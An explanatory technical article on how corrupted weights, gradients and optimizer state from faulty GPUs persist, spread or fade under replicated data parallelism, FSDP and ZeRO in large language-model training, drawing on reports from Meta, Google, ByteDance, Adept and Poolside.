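# How data, tensor and pipeline parallelism spread or erase a corrupted weight shard

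## How training is split across GPUs and what can go wrong on one of them

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and fixed rules for combining them with an input text. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, far more than one chip can hold, so developers train them on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) that work in sync and exchange results over a network. Meta used up to 16,000 GPUs to train Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights. Google does the same with its own chips, called TPUs.

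Each GPU in such a cluster stores a copy of the weights or a piece of them, called a shard. A shard is corrupted if at least one of its weights differs from the value that healthy hardware would have produced with the same data. Sometimes the error stays on the GPU where it arose, but it can also reach every other GPU within one training step, and then the cluster may hold no correct copy to restore from. The outcome depends mostly on how the training software copies and divides the model, and on when the error occurs.

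### One training step

In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds the whole model. Each GPU runs one process of the training job, called a rank. Each rank takes a different part of a batch of examples, processes it independently, averages its results with those of the other ranks and then updates its own copy of the weights (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, *ZeRO*, 2019).

In the forward pass, a rank sends its examples through the network layer by layer. Each layer combines its inputs with its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces predictions, and the rank measures their error as a single number, the loss. In the backward pass, the rank works from the last layer to the first and calculates a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. A weight with a positive gradient should therefore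 be lowered.

The ranks have seen different examples, so their gradients differ. They average them, and the optimizer, the part of the software that changes the weights, applies the average. A popular optimizer called Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, *m* for the gradient *g* and *v* for its square. With the usual settings and a learning rate η, and leaving out small corrections, it updates a weight *w* like this:

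m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²
w ← w − η m / √v

If the gradient is steady, *m* and √*v* have the same size and the weight moves by η, which might be 0.0001. The running averages *m* and *v* are the optimizer state. They carry over from one step to the next, as the weights do, but gradients and activations do not.

Rounding can erase such small moves. GPUs compute fastest with 16-bit numbers, and in the common fp16 format the gap between 1 and the next smaller number is about 0.0005. Subtracting 0.0001 from a weight of 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1, so the weight never moves. The optimizer therefore updates a 32-bit master copy of each weight, which it keeps between steps. The forward and backward passes use a 16-bit working copy, which the software rebuilds from the master copy after each update.

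Rajbhandari and colleagues count 16 bytes of training memory per parameter: 4 for the master copy, 8 for the optimizer state, 2 for the gradient and 2 for the working copy. A model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore needs at least 24 GB for training, although its 16-bit weights fill only 3 GB. The master copy and optimizer state, which persist from step to step, take up three quarters of the 24 GB.

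### How GPUs combine their numbers

Ranks exchange numbers through collective operations, in which every rank takes part at once. Suppose three GPUs have each calculated gradients for the same three weights, A, B and C.

| | Gradients for A, B, C | After reduce-scatter | After all-gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 111 (sum for A) | 111, 222, 333 |
| GPU 1 | 10, 20, 30 | 222 (sum for B) | 111, 222, 333 |
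| GPU 2 | 100, 200, 300 | 333 (sum for C) | 111, 222, 333 |

A reduce-scatter sums the arrays and leaves each GPU with one piece of the sum. An all-gather then gives every GPU the pieces that the others hold. An all-reduce turns the first column of numbers into the last, and NVIDIA's *Collective Communication Functions* specifies that it leaves an identical copy of the result on every rank. A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather is equivalent to an all-reduce, according to NVIDIA's documentation for its communication library, NCCL. Dividing the sums by three gives averages of 37, 74 and 111.

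If GPU 1 miscalculates its gradient for B as 50 instead of 20, the sum for B becomes 252 instead of 222, and all three GPUs hold 252 after the all-gather. Comparing their copies would not detect the error because they all match. The same happens if GPU 1 computes the correct sum but corrupts it before the all-gather, because no other GPU has the sum for B yet. If GPU 1 corrupts its copy after the all-gather, the other two GPUs still hold 222, so a comparison would detect the difference.

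In a 2025 account of hardware faults in its data centres, Meta describes how GPUs in a real run exchange a wrong gradient as if it were correct, and training appears to progress without the model improving. The effects can take weeks or months to notice.

### What each layout copies and what it divides

Replicated data parallelism copies all the weights and optimizer state onto every GPU and divides only the training examples. A replica is a full copy of the weights, whether it is on one GPU or split across several.

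Sharded data parallelism also divides the examples among the ranks, but it splits the optimizer state, the gradients and, in its fullest form, the weights too. ZeRO and FSDP (fully sharded data parallelism) are the standard versions. Each parameter has one owner rank, which stores the master copy, and the other ranks refresh their working copies from it. Hybrid sharding splits the model this way within a group of GPUs and keeps a full copy of the model in each of several groups.

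Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer, so each GPU in a group multiplies by its own slice. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, called a stage, and each GPU sends its activations to the GPU with the next stage. Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs.

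Large runs combine these layouts. In one configuration, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs with 8-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128-way sharded data parallelism (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). If the split was even, each GPU owned about 25 million parameters, or 0.006% of the model. But *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults in language-model training, notes that a fault in a single node can perturb the whole run when data, tensor and pipeline parallelism are combined.

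### Four kinds of wrong number

The damage also depends on which number the fault hits. Take a weight of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.0001.

A wrong stored weight is an error in the master copy. The GPU stores 0.5 as 32 bits, and flipping one of them can turn it into 0.50000006, 1, −0.5 or about 1.7 × 10³⁸, depending on the bit. The optimizer never recalculates the master copy from scratch, but adds a small change to the stored value at each step. The error therefore lasts until training gradually moves the weight somewhere else, or until an operator overwrites it with the state of another replica or of a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the whole training state. Overwriting it this way is called resynchronization. *Gemini* (2023) describes how Google kept redundant copies of the first Gemini models in memory during training and recovered from an intact one after hardware failures. Choosing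 an intact copy is harder when a GPU miscalculates without crashing, because it isn't obvious which copy is corrupted.

If a fault corrupts the optimizer state but not the weight, the weight's next updates will be the wrong size. If the fault sets *v* to zero while the gradient is steady, the next update makes *v* equal to 0.001 g², and the weight moves about 32 times as far as it should. An enormous *v* almost freezes the weight, and the excess in *v* shrinks by only 0.1% per step.

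A wrong gradient lasts for one step, but in that step the ranks average it into the gradient they all use. Adam limits the direct harm because the size of the wrong gradient, *g*, cancels out in the division. Unless *g* overflows the number format, 0.1 g / √(0.001 g²) is about 3.2, and the weight of 0.5 moves by about 0.0003. However, the square of the gradient remains in *v*, so the optimizer state is still wrong after the step.

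A wrong temporary value is an error in an activation, in a partial sum or in the working copy alone. The error disappears when the next batch produces new activations and the software rebuilds the working copy, but its effects can last, usually through the gradients. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from production at ByteDance. A GPU saved a 32-bit number during the forward pass, and one bit had flipped by the time the backward pass read it.

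One defective circuit can cause all four kinds, depending on what it is calculating. The precision of that calculation matters because the optimizer updates the master copies of the weights in 32-bit arithmetic, while most of the forward and backward pass runs in 16-bit. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four of ByteDance's defective GPUs on matrix multiplication. Three made errors in 32-bit arithmetic on their general-purpose cores, but none did in 16-bit arithmetic on their matrix units. A 32-bit defect like this could write a wrong weight directly into a master copy, although the test did not include the optimizer's own operations. In a different chip, Lei and colleagues traced a fault to a matrix unit that miscalculated on inputs the neighbouring vector cores handled correctly.

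### Why error-correcting memory misses faults in arithmetic

Data-centre GPUs use an error-correcting code (ECC) to protect their memory against flipped bits. The memory stores a few check bits with each group of data bits and tests them against the data on every read. ECC can repair a single flipped bit and flag many larger errors.

However, the check bits are computed from the number that reaches the memory, so they can't show whether that number was right. If a faulty circuit adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory stores 5 with valid check bits for 5, and every later read passes the check. This is silent data corruption (SDC): a wrong result from hardware that raises no error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) documented it in the ordinary processors of Facebook's servers, whose error reporting did not capture it. For GPUs, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical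 Report* (2026) from the model developer Poolside points to arithmetic logic and pipeline registers (small stores between the stages of a circuit), which ECC does not cover.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates. Each trial held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 while small test programs ran. About 25,000 trials ended in silent corruption, even though the GPU's memory had ECC. In another 28,000, the GPU reported an error or hung.

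The second finding is that only 1% of the roughly 600 million wrong values were infinities or "not a number" (NaN), the special values that training software often checks for. About 51% were zeros and 48% were ordinary-looking numbers. The simulated chip was a cut-down version with two processing cores and only permanent defects, so the exact shares may differ on real hardware. Still, a run that checks only for NaN and infinity would miss nearly all wrong values of this sort.

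Defective GPUs in production look as healthy as sound ones from the outside. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs and found no correlation between ECC error counts and silent corruption, and no unusual clock speeds or temperatures. Age plays a part, since tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults and 40% appeared about a year after deployment. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, also blame ageing silicon, along with defects that factory tests miss.

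ByteDance's two studies disagree about whether memory causes silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because ECC protects memory. Lei and colleagues, who looked closely at eight faulty machines, attribute one of the eight cases to memory. In that case, the flipped bit in the saved 32-bit number did not trigger ECC. Arithmetic is the main source on present evidence, but a weight can also be corrupted while it is stored.

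### How often it happens

Google gave the first well-known estimate for a large training run. *Gemini* reports that the company expected SDC to affect training "every week or two" at the scale of its Gemini models. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B and attributed six of them to SDC, a count *LLM-PRISM* also reports. That is one every nine days, or one per roughly 3.5 million GPU-hours.

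In a newer study covering 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, Lei and colleagues confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or about one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one every eight days, and a cluster the size of Meta's would have one every five. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean worse hardware, because ByteDance ran a detector during training, while Meta's figure counts interruptions. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss. If the same ratio held for Llama 3, its six interruptions would correspond to about 36 incidents, but the ratio may differ between the two companies' machines.

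The rate can also fall as operators take bad GPUs out of service, as it did at ByteDance, which had 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second. Each fault recurred on the same device. This fits Meta's estimate that silent corruption now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips. By that estimate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would contain around 16 bad ones. Their error rates would vary widely. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had exposed their defective GPUs, the error rate ranged from every run to one in 100 million.

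Google's later report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says the system repeated about 0.25% of training steps because of suspected silent data corruption (SDC), and 6% of those repeats turned out to involve real hardware corruption. That is about one corrupted step in 6,700. This rate can't be converted directly into incidents per week, because one intermittently faulty chip can corrupt several steps before operators remove it. It also excludes corruption too slight to make a step look suspicious.

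### Accidents and attackers

All of these rates describe accidents. A worn circuit can corrupt any number that passes through it, and the result is often zero or a value of no particular use to anyone. A person who has gained control of a GPU can choose which number to change, when, and by how much, and can keep the change small enough to look like ordinary variation. They may also be able to falsify the checks that the GPU runs on itself. A corrupted number takes the same paths through the cluster in both cases, because an all-gather distributes whatever number the sending rank supplies. But the rate of one incident per two million GPU-hours covers only hardware faults, so it can't be used to estimate how often an intruder would corrupt a weight or how much harm the chosen value would do.

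## Replicated data parallelism: a faulty copy that stays different

When one GPU corrupts a weight in replicated data parallelism, the other GPUs still have correct copies, but training doesn't use them to repair the corrupted one. The GPUs average their gradients at every step but never their weights, so the faulty replica stays different from the others until something outside the ordinary training step overwrites it.

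Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023), in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, describe how they met this problem while training large models at Adept, an AI start-up. They reduce a training step to three equations, which look like this in slightly simplified notation:

1. gᵢ = f(dataᵢ, w). Machine *i* calculates a gradient from its own examples and the shared weights.
2. g = the sum of all gᵢ. An all-reduce gives every machine this sum.
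3. (w, s) ← u(w, s, g). Each machine updates its own copy of the weights *w* and the optimizer state *s*.

The third equation has no subscripts because every machine should get the same result. Nothing in the equation enforces that.

A fault in equation 1 corrupts the sum that every machine applies, so the replicas remain identical and only repeating the calculation would expose the error. Some training software already runs the forward pass twice to save memory, and comparing the two results would catch some of these errors. However, developers are moving away from that method because it slows training.

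A fault in equation 3 changes the weights or optimizer state on one machine only, and a comparison will find the odd one out.

### Adept's search for the faulty machine

Adept's investigation began when the loss in a training run became NaN. Elsen and colleagues restarted from the last good checkpoint on the same machines. The loss followed the same curve but became NaN at a different step. This suggested faulty hardware but didn't prove it, because two runs on sound GPUs can also differ. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that varies, and rounding makes (a + b) + c slightly different from a + (b + c).

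They therefore switched to a deterministic mode, in which working hardware produces exactly the same numbers every time. The new runs matched exactly until the first NaN, which still came at a different step in each run. Then one run's loss differed slightly from that of all the previous runs, without a NaN. Nobody would have noticed without those runs to compare it with, and the GPUs' memory error counters showed nothing unusual.

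To find the faulty machine, the team ran the deterministic job separately on every machine and compared the results. One machine's result differed within 1,000 seconds. In Adept's later experience, an error usually appears within that time, rarely takes up to 10,000 seconds and almost never takes longer. After the team replaced the machine, the job ran for weeks without a NaN. Tests of matrix multiplication alone only sometimes confirmed such a fault, because a training run also uses memory, the links between machines and other circuits.

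### Checksums that split the machines into groups

The run with the slightly different loss raised the possibility that earlier runs had gone wrong unnoticed. Adept's remedy was to have each machine calculate a checksum of its weights and optimizer state at regular intervals. A checksum is a short number calculated from a large amount of data, and it almost certainly changes if any of the data changes. The machines only need to exchange a few bytes to find out whether they agree. (The test is impossible under full sharding, where no two machines hold the same state.)

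Elsen and colleagues expected a fault to leave one machine with a different checksum from all the others. They did see this, but in another case a third of the machines had one checksum and two thirds had another. The same random error could not plausibly have struck a third of the machines independently, and the team could not tell which group was right.

They traced the pattern to how an all-reduce passes numbers along. The machines commonly form a ring, and each one sends only to its neighbour. Partial sums travel round the ring during the reduce-scatter. The finished sums then travel round it during the all-gather, when each machine stores what it receives and passes it on.

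Suppose 12 machines form a ring and machine 1 has the finished sum for some weight. If the number changes on its way from machine 8 to machine 9, machines 9 to 12 all store the wrong value, while the first eight have the right one. This is the split that Adept saw. If the number changes between machines 4 and 5 instead, eight of the 12 machines store the wrong value, and a majority vote would choose the wrong group. The error can happen at any of 11 transfers. The wrong group is larger for five of them and the same size for one, so a majority vote can't reliably identify the correct copy.

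Adept recovered by returning to a checkpoint old enough that the team felt sure it was clean. Elsen and colleagues think that hardware which makes undetectable errors will probably also make detectable ones. If so, a machine that causes a mismatch in equation 3 may already have been contributing wrong gradients through equation 1 for some time. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a case at Poolside that is consistent with this. One machine corrupted a run so badly that the gradients became enormous, and it had already caused subtle symptoms in earlier runs.

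### Why averaging gradients does not repair a replica

In equation 2, the machines average their gradients, and each machine adds the resulting change to whatever weight it already has, so the averaging doesn't pull a deviating replica back to the others. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, has a standard module for replicated data parallelism called DDP. PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* explains that DDP's replicas stay equal because they start from the same state and receive the same averaged gradients at every step. If a fault changes one replica's state, applying the same averaged gradients to every replica preserves the difference.

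A model with a single weight shows what happens next. Let w∗ be the best value of the weight, and let the loss on every replica be h(w − w∗)²/2, where h is the curvature of the loss. The gradient is then h(w − w∗). Of N replicas, N − 1 hold the value w, and a faulty one holds w + δ. The average gradient is

[(N − 1) h(w − w∗) + h(w + δ − w∗)] / N = h(w + δ/N − w∗)

Every replica subtracts the learning rate η times this number from its weight. All of them move by the same amount, so the faulty replica is still δ away from the others after the step, and after every later step. They stop moving when the average gradient reaches zero, which happens at these values:

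healthy replicas: w∗ − δ/N
faulty replica: w∗ + (1 − 1/N) δ

With 64 replicas and an offset of 0.64, the healthy replicas settle 0.01 below the best value and the faulty one settles 0.63 above it. The faulty replica's gradient is then 0.63h and the other 63 gradients are −0.01h each, so the gradients sum to zero and no replica moves. Training has removed less than 2% of the faulty replica's error and given every healthy replica a small error. If ηh is 0.1, the healthy replicas complete 99% of their shift in 44 steps.

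The offset persists for any loss function and in models with billions of weights. It also persists under Adam, as long as all replicas have the same optimizer state. Rounding can make it drift by tiny amounts, and weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero, makes it fade slowly. The resting points of −0.01 and +0.63, however, require a quadratic loss with the same h and w∗ on every replica, gradients without noise, and a learning rate low enough for training to settle. In a real network, the wrong weight would also change the gradients of other weights, and all replicas would partly adapt to an error that only one of them has.

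A fault in the optimizer state can fade until the replicas' optimizer states agree again, but still leave a lasting offset in the weight. Suppose that Adam's running average *m* is too high by Δ on one replica. Because that replica receives the same gradients as the others, the error in *m* shrinks by 10% per step, and less than 1% of it is left after 50 steps. In the meantime, it moves the weight by an extra ηΔ/√v in the first step, 0.9 times as much in the second, and so on, for a total offset of about 10ηΔ/√v.

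An enormous offset can't stay on one replica. The faulty replica calculates its gradients with the wrong weight, and if a gradient overflows and becomes NaN, the sum becomes NaN on every machine.

### What makes replicas equal again

DDP makes the replicas equal once, when the program starts, by sending the weights of the rank 0 process to all the others. After that, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.parallel.distributed*, "Parameters are never broadcast between processes," so broadcasting neither corrects nor spreads a later error in one replica's weights. DDP treats buffers differently. These are stored numbers that the optimizer doesn't train, such as the running statistics in some normalization layers. Rank 0 sends its buffers to all the others at every step, which corrects a wrong buffer on any other rank within a step but spreads a wrong buffer on rank 0 just as fast.

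Restarting from a checkpoint also makes replicas equal, so it matters which replica wrote the checkpoint. In the PyTorch tutorial *Getting Started with Distributed Data Parallel* (2019), Li recommends saving the model from one process and loading it on all of them, to avoid writing the same data many times. Li justifies this by assuming that all processes have the same parameters, and the example code saves from rank 0.

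In the example with 64 replicas, if a healthy replica writes the checkpoint, all 64 restart 0.01 below the best value. The offset is gone, and training soon removes the small remaining error. If the faulty replica writes the checkpoint, all 64 restart 0.63 above the best value, and the cluster has no correct copy left. Every gradient now points back towards w∗, so training can reduce the error, but if Adam moves the weight by 0.0001 per step, this takes at least 6,300 steps. The finished model is the last checkpoint, so it also depends on which replica writes it. If the fault is equally likely to strike any of the 64 replicas, the chance that it strikes the one that writes is 1 in 64.

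Poolside's Laguna models were large enough that each replica spanned many GPUs, but the same principle applied. One replica's machines wrote each checkpoint, and at a restart one replica read it and sent the weights to the others. A restart for an unrelated reason, such as a crashed machine, would therefore have erased any difference on a replica that hadn't written the checkpoint, along with the evidence of it.

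Checkpointing can create a difference too. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a bug in the checkpointing code that left rank 0 with 64-bit versions of the decay factors for the optimizer's running averages, while the other ranks had 32-bit versions. For a factor of 0.9, the two versions differ by about 0.00000002. All ranks received the same gradients but applied slightly different updates, so rank 0 slowly drifted away from the others. Poolside discovered this by regularly comparing hashes across replicas, which work like Adept's checksums.

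An operator can also copy weights from a replica known to be sound, as often as the network allows. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They obtained 15 defective machines from a cloud provider, paired each with a sound one and trained the same model on both. In one experiment, they overwrote the defective machine's weights with the sound machine's after every step, so that errors could not build up in the weights. On the worst machine, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. Without the copying, the defective machines' weights drifted further and further from the correct ones, while their training loss remained nearly identical to that of the sound machines.

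Each of those machines trained alone, using only its own gradients. In a data-parallel run, averaging gradients across machines would keep the faulty machine close to the others, and all of them would drift together away from the weights that a fault-free run would have reached. Comparing the replicas could not reveal this drift.

Averaging the weights themselves would repair a replica. In the example, a single round of averaging would bring all 64 replicas from their resting points to exactly w∗. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training language models over the internet in which replicas average their weights at intervals, one segment of the model at a time. It reports that when a round of averaging failed, the replicas temporarily grew further apart, and the next successful round erased the difference, with no measurable effect on the training loss. These communication failures left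 moderate differences, but a weight of 10³⁸ on one replica would ruin the average for all of them.

### How far a wrong gradient can move the weights

A wrong gradient leaves no correct replica to restore from, so the damage depends on how much that gradient can change the weights. DDP divides each gradient by the number of replicas, so an error on one of 64 machines shrinks to 1/64 of its size. The worst error in Ma and colleagues' experiment would then fall from 5.1% of one machine's gradient to 0.08%. If the faulty machine makes the same error *e* at every step, the one-weight model settles e/(Nh) away from the best value.

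However, dividing by N only helps if the error is moderate, and the all-reduce doesn't limit its size. In Poolside's case, the gradient's overall size peaked at about a million. The defect had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs because the activations were smaller.

Most developers limit the gradient with a technique called clipping. The software calculates the norm of the whole gradient, ‖g‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its elements. It then multiplies every element by the same factor:

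min(1, λ/‖g‖)

The clipping threshold λ is usually fixed. *ZClip* (2025) lists the original Transformer, PaLM and LLaMA as models trained this way, and uses a threshold of 1.0 for comparison in its tests.

In a model with a billion weights and a normal gradient norm of 0.5, a typical gradient element is about 0.000016. If a fault raises one element of the averaged gradient to a million, clipping the norm to 1 divides every element by about a million. The wrong element becomes 1, which is still about 60,000 times the typical size, and the correct elements shrink almost to zero. Adam's running averages still move the other weights, but those weights end up about one normal step behind.

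A smaller error can escape clipping. If the fault raises the element to 0.3, the norm grows from 0.5 to 0.58 and stays below the threshold, although that element is now about 19,000 times its typical size. Clipping also adds a calculation that can go wrong. Each replica calculates the norm for itself, so if one GPU gets it wrong, that GPU scales its entire gradient differently from the others, and all of its weights can end up different.

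Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdaGC*, list silent GPU errors among the causes of sudden jumps in the loss and argue that a single clipping threshold for the whole model can't suppress an abnormal gradient in one part of it. They clip each weight matrix separately, relative to a running average of its own past norms, so an error in one matrix no longer shrinks the gradients of the others. This eliminated jumps in the loss in their tests on three language models. The jumps they reproduced to motivate the method came from optimizer settings and low numerical precision, so it's less clear how well it would handle a defective GPU.

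Adam also limits how far each weight can move in a single step. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) shows that this limit is η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), where β₁ and β₂ are the decay rates of the two running averages. With the default values of 0.9 and 0.999, it is about 3.2η. The paper derives the limit for a weight whose gradient has been zero at every earlier step. The same limit applies when an error makes the gradient so large that all earlier gradients are negligible beside it. In ordinary training, the limit is closer to η.

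The wrong gradient stays in *m* after the first step and keeps moving the weight, by 10% less each step. These movements add up to about 32η, so with a learning rate of 0.0001, one wrong gradient can move a weight of 0.5 to about 0.497 or 0.503. Clipping barely changes this, because Adam cancels out the gradient's size.

The longer-lasting damage is to *v*. In the example with a billion weights, the clipped element of 1 makes √v about 2,000 times too large, so the weight moves at about 1/2,000 of its normal speed. √v takes about 14,000 steps to return to within a factor of two of its normal value, compared with about 42,000 without clipping. Clipping helps here mainly by shortening the time the weight is almost frozen. β₂ affects the recovery time even more. With a β₂ of 0.95, which many developers of language models use, recovery after clipping takes only about 350 steps.

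In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated a milder case, in which gradients averaged 0.1 and jumped once to 10. The jump affected *m* for about 50 steps and *v* for more than 200. They also found that gradients up to 1,000 times their typical size occur in ordinary training of small language models, so a very large gradient alone is not evidence of a broken GPU.

When an all-gather leaves only some machines with the wrong sum, as at Adept, this freezing widens the gap between their copies of the weight and the others. Only the machines that stored the wrong sum have an inflated *v*, so their copies hardly move while the other machines continue to train theirs. The gap keeps growing until *v* has faded.

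These limits don't apply to a wrong value written directly into a stored weight, because neither clipping nor Adam checks the weight itself. Adam's limit also applies to each weight separately, so a defective GPU that miscalculates the gradients of a whole matrix can push millions of weights by 32η each in the wrong direction. This may do far more harm than one weight with a large error.

### What the averaged loss conceals

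Operators usually watch the loss averaged over all replicas. In the example with 64 replicas, the faulty replica's loss is about 0.2h above normal, but the average rises by only 0.003h. If h is 1 and the normal loss is 2, the faulty replica's loss would be 2.2 and the average would be 2.003, an increase that is easy to mistake for ordinary fluctuation.

In *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied differences between processes that are hidden when gradients are averaged. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on eight AI chips using DDP, and recorded each chip's loss and gradient norm before the all-reduce. In the first run, all eight processes had the same random seed, which controls the order of the training examples. In the second, one process had a different seed, and in the third, every process had its own.

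The losses and gradient norms of the individual chips were further apart when the seeds differed more. Li and colleagues report that the averaged loss curves remained smooth and hid much of this disagreement, although they also describe larger deviations in the loss curves of the second and third runs. They propose that operators monitor the spread of the losses, the spread of the gradient norms, and how closely the gradients of different chips point in the same direction. All three measures use numbers that training already produces.

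A replica with an offset weight should also stand out by its own loss if the offset is large enough. A smaller offset would be hard to see, because the replicas process different examples and their losses vary anyway. Li and colleagues did not test this. They varied only the seeds and assumed that an all-reduce keeps the weights identical on every chip, but Adept's checksums show that it doesn't on faulty hardware.

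## FSDP and ZeRO: one owner for each parameter

In fully sharded data parallelism, only a weight's owner stores and updates the master copy, and the other ranks compute with the value the owner sends them. If the master copy is wrong, every rank uses the wrong value within a step and no correct copy remains. But every rank's gradient then pushes the weight back towards a good value, which doesn't happen when the error stays on one replica.

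A miscalculated weight update stays on one machine in DDP but spreads to every rank in FSDP, because the two update weights at different times. *Getting Started with Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2)*, by Feng, Constable and Mao, describes FSDP as a decomposition of DDP's all-reduce into a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. In DDP, both operations carry gradients, and every rank then performs the same update on its own weights. In FSDP, the reduce-scatter carries gradients to the owners, each owner updates its weights, and the all-gather carries the updated weights to every rank.

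### The three stages of ZeRO

ZeRO is short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer. Rajbhandari and colleagues designed it to save memory. They observed that replicated data parallelism keeps everything on every GPU all the time, although a GPU needs a layer's weights only while it is working on that layer. ZeRO removes the duplicates in three stages. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate the following memory per GPU, not counting activations:

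| | Master copy and optimizer state | Gradients | Working copy | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated | whole | whole | whole | 120 GB |
| Stage 1 | 1/64 | whole | whole | 31.4 GB |
| Stage 2 | 1/64 | 1/64 | whole | 16.6 GB |
| Stage 3 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1.9 GB |

ZeRO stages 1 and 2 send no more data over the network than replicated data parallelism does, while stage 3 sends 50% more. ZeRO removes the duplicates that an operator would need to detect or repair a wrong weight, including the most important ones in stage 1.

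NVIDIA's *Distributed Optimizer* explains how the company's Megatron training software implements stage 1, using an example with 4 ranks and 16 weights. After the reduce-scatter, each rank has correct gradient sums for four weights, and the other 12 entries in its gradient buffer are garbage. Each rank updates the 32-bit master copies of its four weights and rounds them to 16 bits. An all-gather then gives every rank all 16 updated weights.

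Every rank ends the step with a complete working copy of the weights, as in replicated data parallelism, but computes only a quarter of it. The owner of the first four weights rewrites them on all four ranks at every step. Stage 2 differs only in that each rank frees the gradients it doesn't need as soon as their owners have received them. This saves memory but doesn't change where the weights come from, so a wrong weight spreads the same way in stages 1 and 2.

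### One step of FSDP

FSDP is PyTorch's version of stage 3. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *PyTorch FSDP*, describe how it splits a model into units, such as one or two layers each, and assembles the full weights of one unit at a time. The current version, FSDP2, stores the shards differently but follows the same cycle. Suppose that rank 2 of 64 owns a weight of 0.5. In a typical mixed-precision run, one step goes like this:

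1. **All-gather.** Rank 2 rounds its 32-bit master copy to 16 bits and sends it to the other ranks, which send their own shards in return. Every rank now has all the unit's weights.
2. **Forward pass.** Each rank runs the unit on its own examples.
3. **Discard.** Each rank frees the weights it gathered from others.
4. **Second all-gather.** When the backward pass reaches the unit, the owners send the weights again.
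5. **Backward pass.** Each rank calculates gradients for all the unit's weights from its own examples and then frees the gathered weights.
6. **Reduce-scatter.** The ranks average their gradients, and rank 2 receives the averages for the weights it owns.
7. **Update.** Once the backward pass has gone through every unit, rank 2 updates its master copies and its part of the optimizer state.

Some runs skip the first discard and the second all-gather to save time. According to PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), FSDP2 does this by default for the outermost part of the model, because the backward pass usually needs it immediately.

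How the software cuts the shards determines which weights a faulty owner can damage. The original FSDP joins all the weights in a unit into one long list and cuts it into equal pieces. FSDP2 cuts each matrix by rows, so with 64 ranks and a matrix of 8,192 rows, each rank owns 128 rows. A GPU that miscalculates updates can then damage its rows in every matrix in the model. *MatrixFSDP* (2026) assigns complete matrices to single ranks instead, so the same GPU would damage fewer matrices but could corrupt each one entirely.

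### Errors that disappear with the working copy

Suppose a fault changes rank 0's gathered copy of the weight from 0.5 to 1 just before the forward pass. Rank 0 processes its examples with the wrong weight, while the other 63 ranks use 0.5. Rank 0 then frees the copy, and the second all-gather delivers 0.5 again, so the wrong weight lasts only for the forward pass through one unit.

The fault's effect on the gradients lasts longer. Rank 0's activations are wrong from this layer onwards, so its gradients are wrong for many of the model's weights, including those in earlier layers. The reduce-scatter averages these gradients with those of the other ranks, which divides the error by 64, and sends the results to the owners. The owners then update their master copies, so the error also affects weights that the fault did not corrupt directly.

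If the software keeps the gathered weights between the two passes, rank 0 uses the wrong value in both. Many runs add up gradients over several small batches, called microbatches, before each update, and FSDP2 can keep the gathered weights across these microbatches, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). In ZeRO stages 1 and 2, each rank normally holds its complete working copy throughout the step, so a wrong value in it affects every microbatch until the next all-gather overwrites it.

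The all-gather can also introduce an error. At Adept, such an error split the machines into two groups with different weights, because each machine permanently updated its weights with the gradient sum it received. FSDP's all-gather carries weights instead of gradient sums. If a weight changes on its way from rank 8 to rank 9, rank 9 and the ranks after it in the ring compute with the wrong value and then discard it. The same faulty link would therefore produce a wrong gradient instead of a lasting split between machines.

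In some systems, a temporary error can reach every rank without changing a master copy. FSDP2 rounds the master copy again for each all-gather. But *SS-HSDP* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how its own system and NVIDIA's Megatron-FSDP keep the rounded shard and reuse it for every microbatch. If a fault changes this shard, the owner sends the wrong value to every rank until the next update, when a newly rounded shard replaces it.

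Very low precision can make such an error larger. SS-HSDP can store weights in 8 bits each, with one scale shared by each block of 32 × 32 weights. The scale is a power of two, and flipping any one of its bits multiplies or divides all 1,024 weights by at least two. The master copies remain correct, so the next update removes this error too, but not the effect of the gradients computed with it.

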